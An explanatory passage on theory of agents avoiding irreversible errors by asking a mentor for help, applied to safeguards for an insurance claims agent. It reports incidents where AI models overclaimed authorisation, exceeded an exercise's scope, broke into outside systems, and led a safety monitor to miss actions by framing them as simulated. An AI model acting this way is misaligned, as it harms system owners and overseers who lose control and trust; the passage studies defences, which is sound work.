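These calculations treat each decision separately and assign a numerical loss to every error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreparable errors. At each step, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the probability of surviving all the steps is the product of the payoffs. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

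The agent has to decide which inputs are familiar enough to handle alone. The theory assumes what the researchers call local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x. For any two inputs x and x′, there must be a constant L such that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If the agent handles x by copying the mentor's action for x′, safety changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Copying from a close enough case is therefore nearly as safe as asking the mentor.

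With this assumption alone, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help is still almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples, a method exists whose added risk and rate of questions both approach zero over time.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent first works out what it would do, then finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor took the same action. If that case is further from the current one than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor for help. They note that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy is simple.

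The burst-pipe claim shows how strong this assumption is. Suppose that paying is entirely safe when the claimant owns the house and certainly disastrous when they don't. If an owner's claim and a non-owner's claim are 0.01 apart, L must be at least 100, and the agent must treat one as unfamiliar even if it has seen the other. If the description leaves out who owned the house, the distance is zero and no value of L works. Plaut and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray look alike, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a distance measure based only on size. A better measure would place the two spots far apart.

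Under the theory, the agent doesn't need to know the right description, only how far a new case is from its nearest neighbour under that description. For structural novelty, measuring that distance is still the hardest part, because an agent that could do so would already recognise new cases. The theory shows what an agent could safely do with this ability, but not how to give it to a language model.

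The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of features. Over T cases described by n features, the limit that Plaut and colleagues prove on the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Leaving out constant factors, this upper limit is about 32,000 questions for a million cases with one feature, 534,000 with ten, and 934,000 with 100. With 100 features, the agent could therefore end up asking about nearly every case. A real agent might need far fewer questions, but embeddings typically have hundreds of features or more.

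### Safeguards for agents that decide by analogy

An agent that settles claims by finding similar past decisions works much like the agent in this theory, except that it measures similarity with an embedding or its own judgement. The insurer can't assume that either method will rate the former owner's claim as very different from the others, so it needs safeguards that don't rely entirely on the agent's measure of similarity.

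#### A required list of distinctions

The insurer could require the agent to list how a claim differs from its closest precedent before paying, and to explain why none of the differences changes the outcome. No direct test of this seems to exist for agents, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the trade-secret cases, models listed labelled distinctions perfectly but often misjudged which were significant. The model that put the phone in the drawer had first restated its task correctly, so an agent can write down the right fact and still not use it.

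Specific questions may work better than open ones. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not extend that far. The follow-up question was leading, so the model may have just been agreeing. A fair test would ask the same question in cases where the owner had given permission and count how often the model wrongly denied having it.

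The insurer could ask the agent a specific question, such as "Who owned the house on the day of the damage, and which document shows it?" This would catch the former owner, but someone has to think of the question first. A general question about unusual features covers more cases, but the agent can answer it by listing differences that don't matter.

#### A separate novelty check

A second model could examine each claim without deciding it. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tried this for robots in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. They looked for odd combinations of individually familiar things, such as a truck carrying traffic lights or a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. A car's vision system can identify each object correctly and still brake on a motorway. This is close to structural novelty, since only the relation between the objects is unusual.

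In their driving simulator, software turned the car's camera images into a list of objects and their surroundings twice a second. GPT-3.5-era software then checked the list step by step for anything that could mislead the car. The researchers report that this monitor identified the anomalies effectively and mostly agreed with human judgement. It was less useful for a robot arm with a learned control system, which often failed for no reason a person could identify. The driving test was also easier than the insurer's problem in one respect, because anyone who reads the description would find a traffic light on a truck odd.

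At least one run of the check should see the case without the agent's argument for its decision. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor needed the reasoning. The actions looked so much like an ordinary exercise that it caught the problem only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. Running the check both with and without the reasoning would cover both situations but would raise more false alarms.

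An insurer can test such a check by adding invented claims to the queue. Some would change one relation in an ordinary claim, and others, as controls, would change only a name or a date. The insurer could then use the resulting catch rate and false-alarm rate in its escalation rule. The catch rate would apply only to the kinds of change that someone had thought to test.

#### Sampled human review

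A person can also review a random sample of decisions, including those that neither the agent nor a detector flagged. None of these studies tests this, but the case for it is mostly arithmetic. In the insurer's example, 1% of claims are new and the agent gets 40% of those wrong, so 0.4% of all decisions are errors on new claims. The chance that a random sample of m decisions includes at least one of them is

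1 − 0.996^m

This is 55% for 200 decisions and 95% for about 750, which would cost $15,000 at $20 each. The sample would include few of the errors, but the insurer could identify a type of claim that the agent mishandles from a single example and then search for the rest.

Complaints and appeals don't replace sampling, because they reveal only some errors. A homeowner whose claim the agent wrongly refuses has a reason to appeal and will usually say what the agent missed. That explanation may help a model that reviews the appeal, since models could verify the invented drug facts before they could produce them. But a former owner who receives an undeserved payment is unlikely to complain, so the insurer should sample payments more heavily than refusals. Reviewers should also decide the claim before they see the agent's decision. People in the water-jar experiments applied a practised method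 where it no longer worked, and a reviewer who has just approved 50 burst-pipe claims may do the same.

#### Written guidance and training

Developers can write down how a model should behave in unfamiliar situations, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Tests of shorter instructions suggest how much such guidance might achieve. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise directly before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. With one turn in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. It never stopped without a reminder. In a run that lasts hours, general guidance given at the start would be many more than three turns away from later actions, so repeating the relevant part just before a payment or other irreversible step would probably work better.

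Instructions also work better if they give the agent an alternative to continuing. Anthropic told its research model that if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the task with a command, as long as it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of losing its original target. By contrast, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but another configuration error prevented it, and it went on to break into outside systems. An insurer that wants its agent to escalate should make sure the referral button works and the agent's performance score doesn't penalise justified referrals.

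Training can make the behaviour more reliable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions. It became better at both asking and completing tasks, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other. Anthropic built impossible training tasks and rewarded the model for accepting that they couldn't be done. It left these tasks out when training the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, and a later version trained with more of them explained away inconvenient evidence less often.
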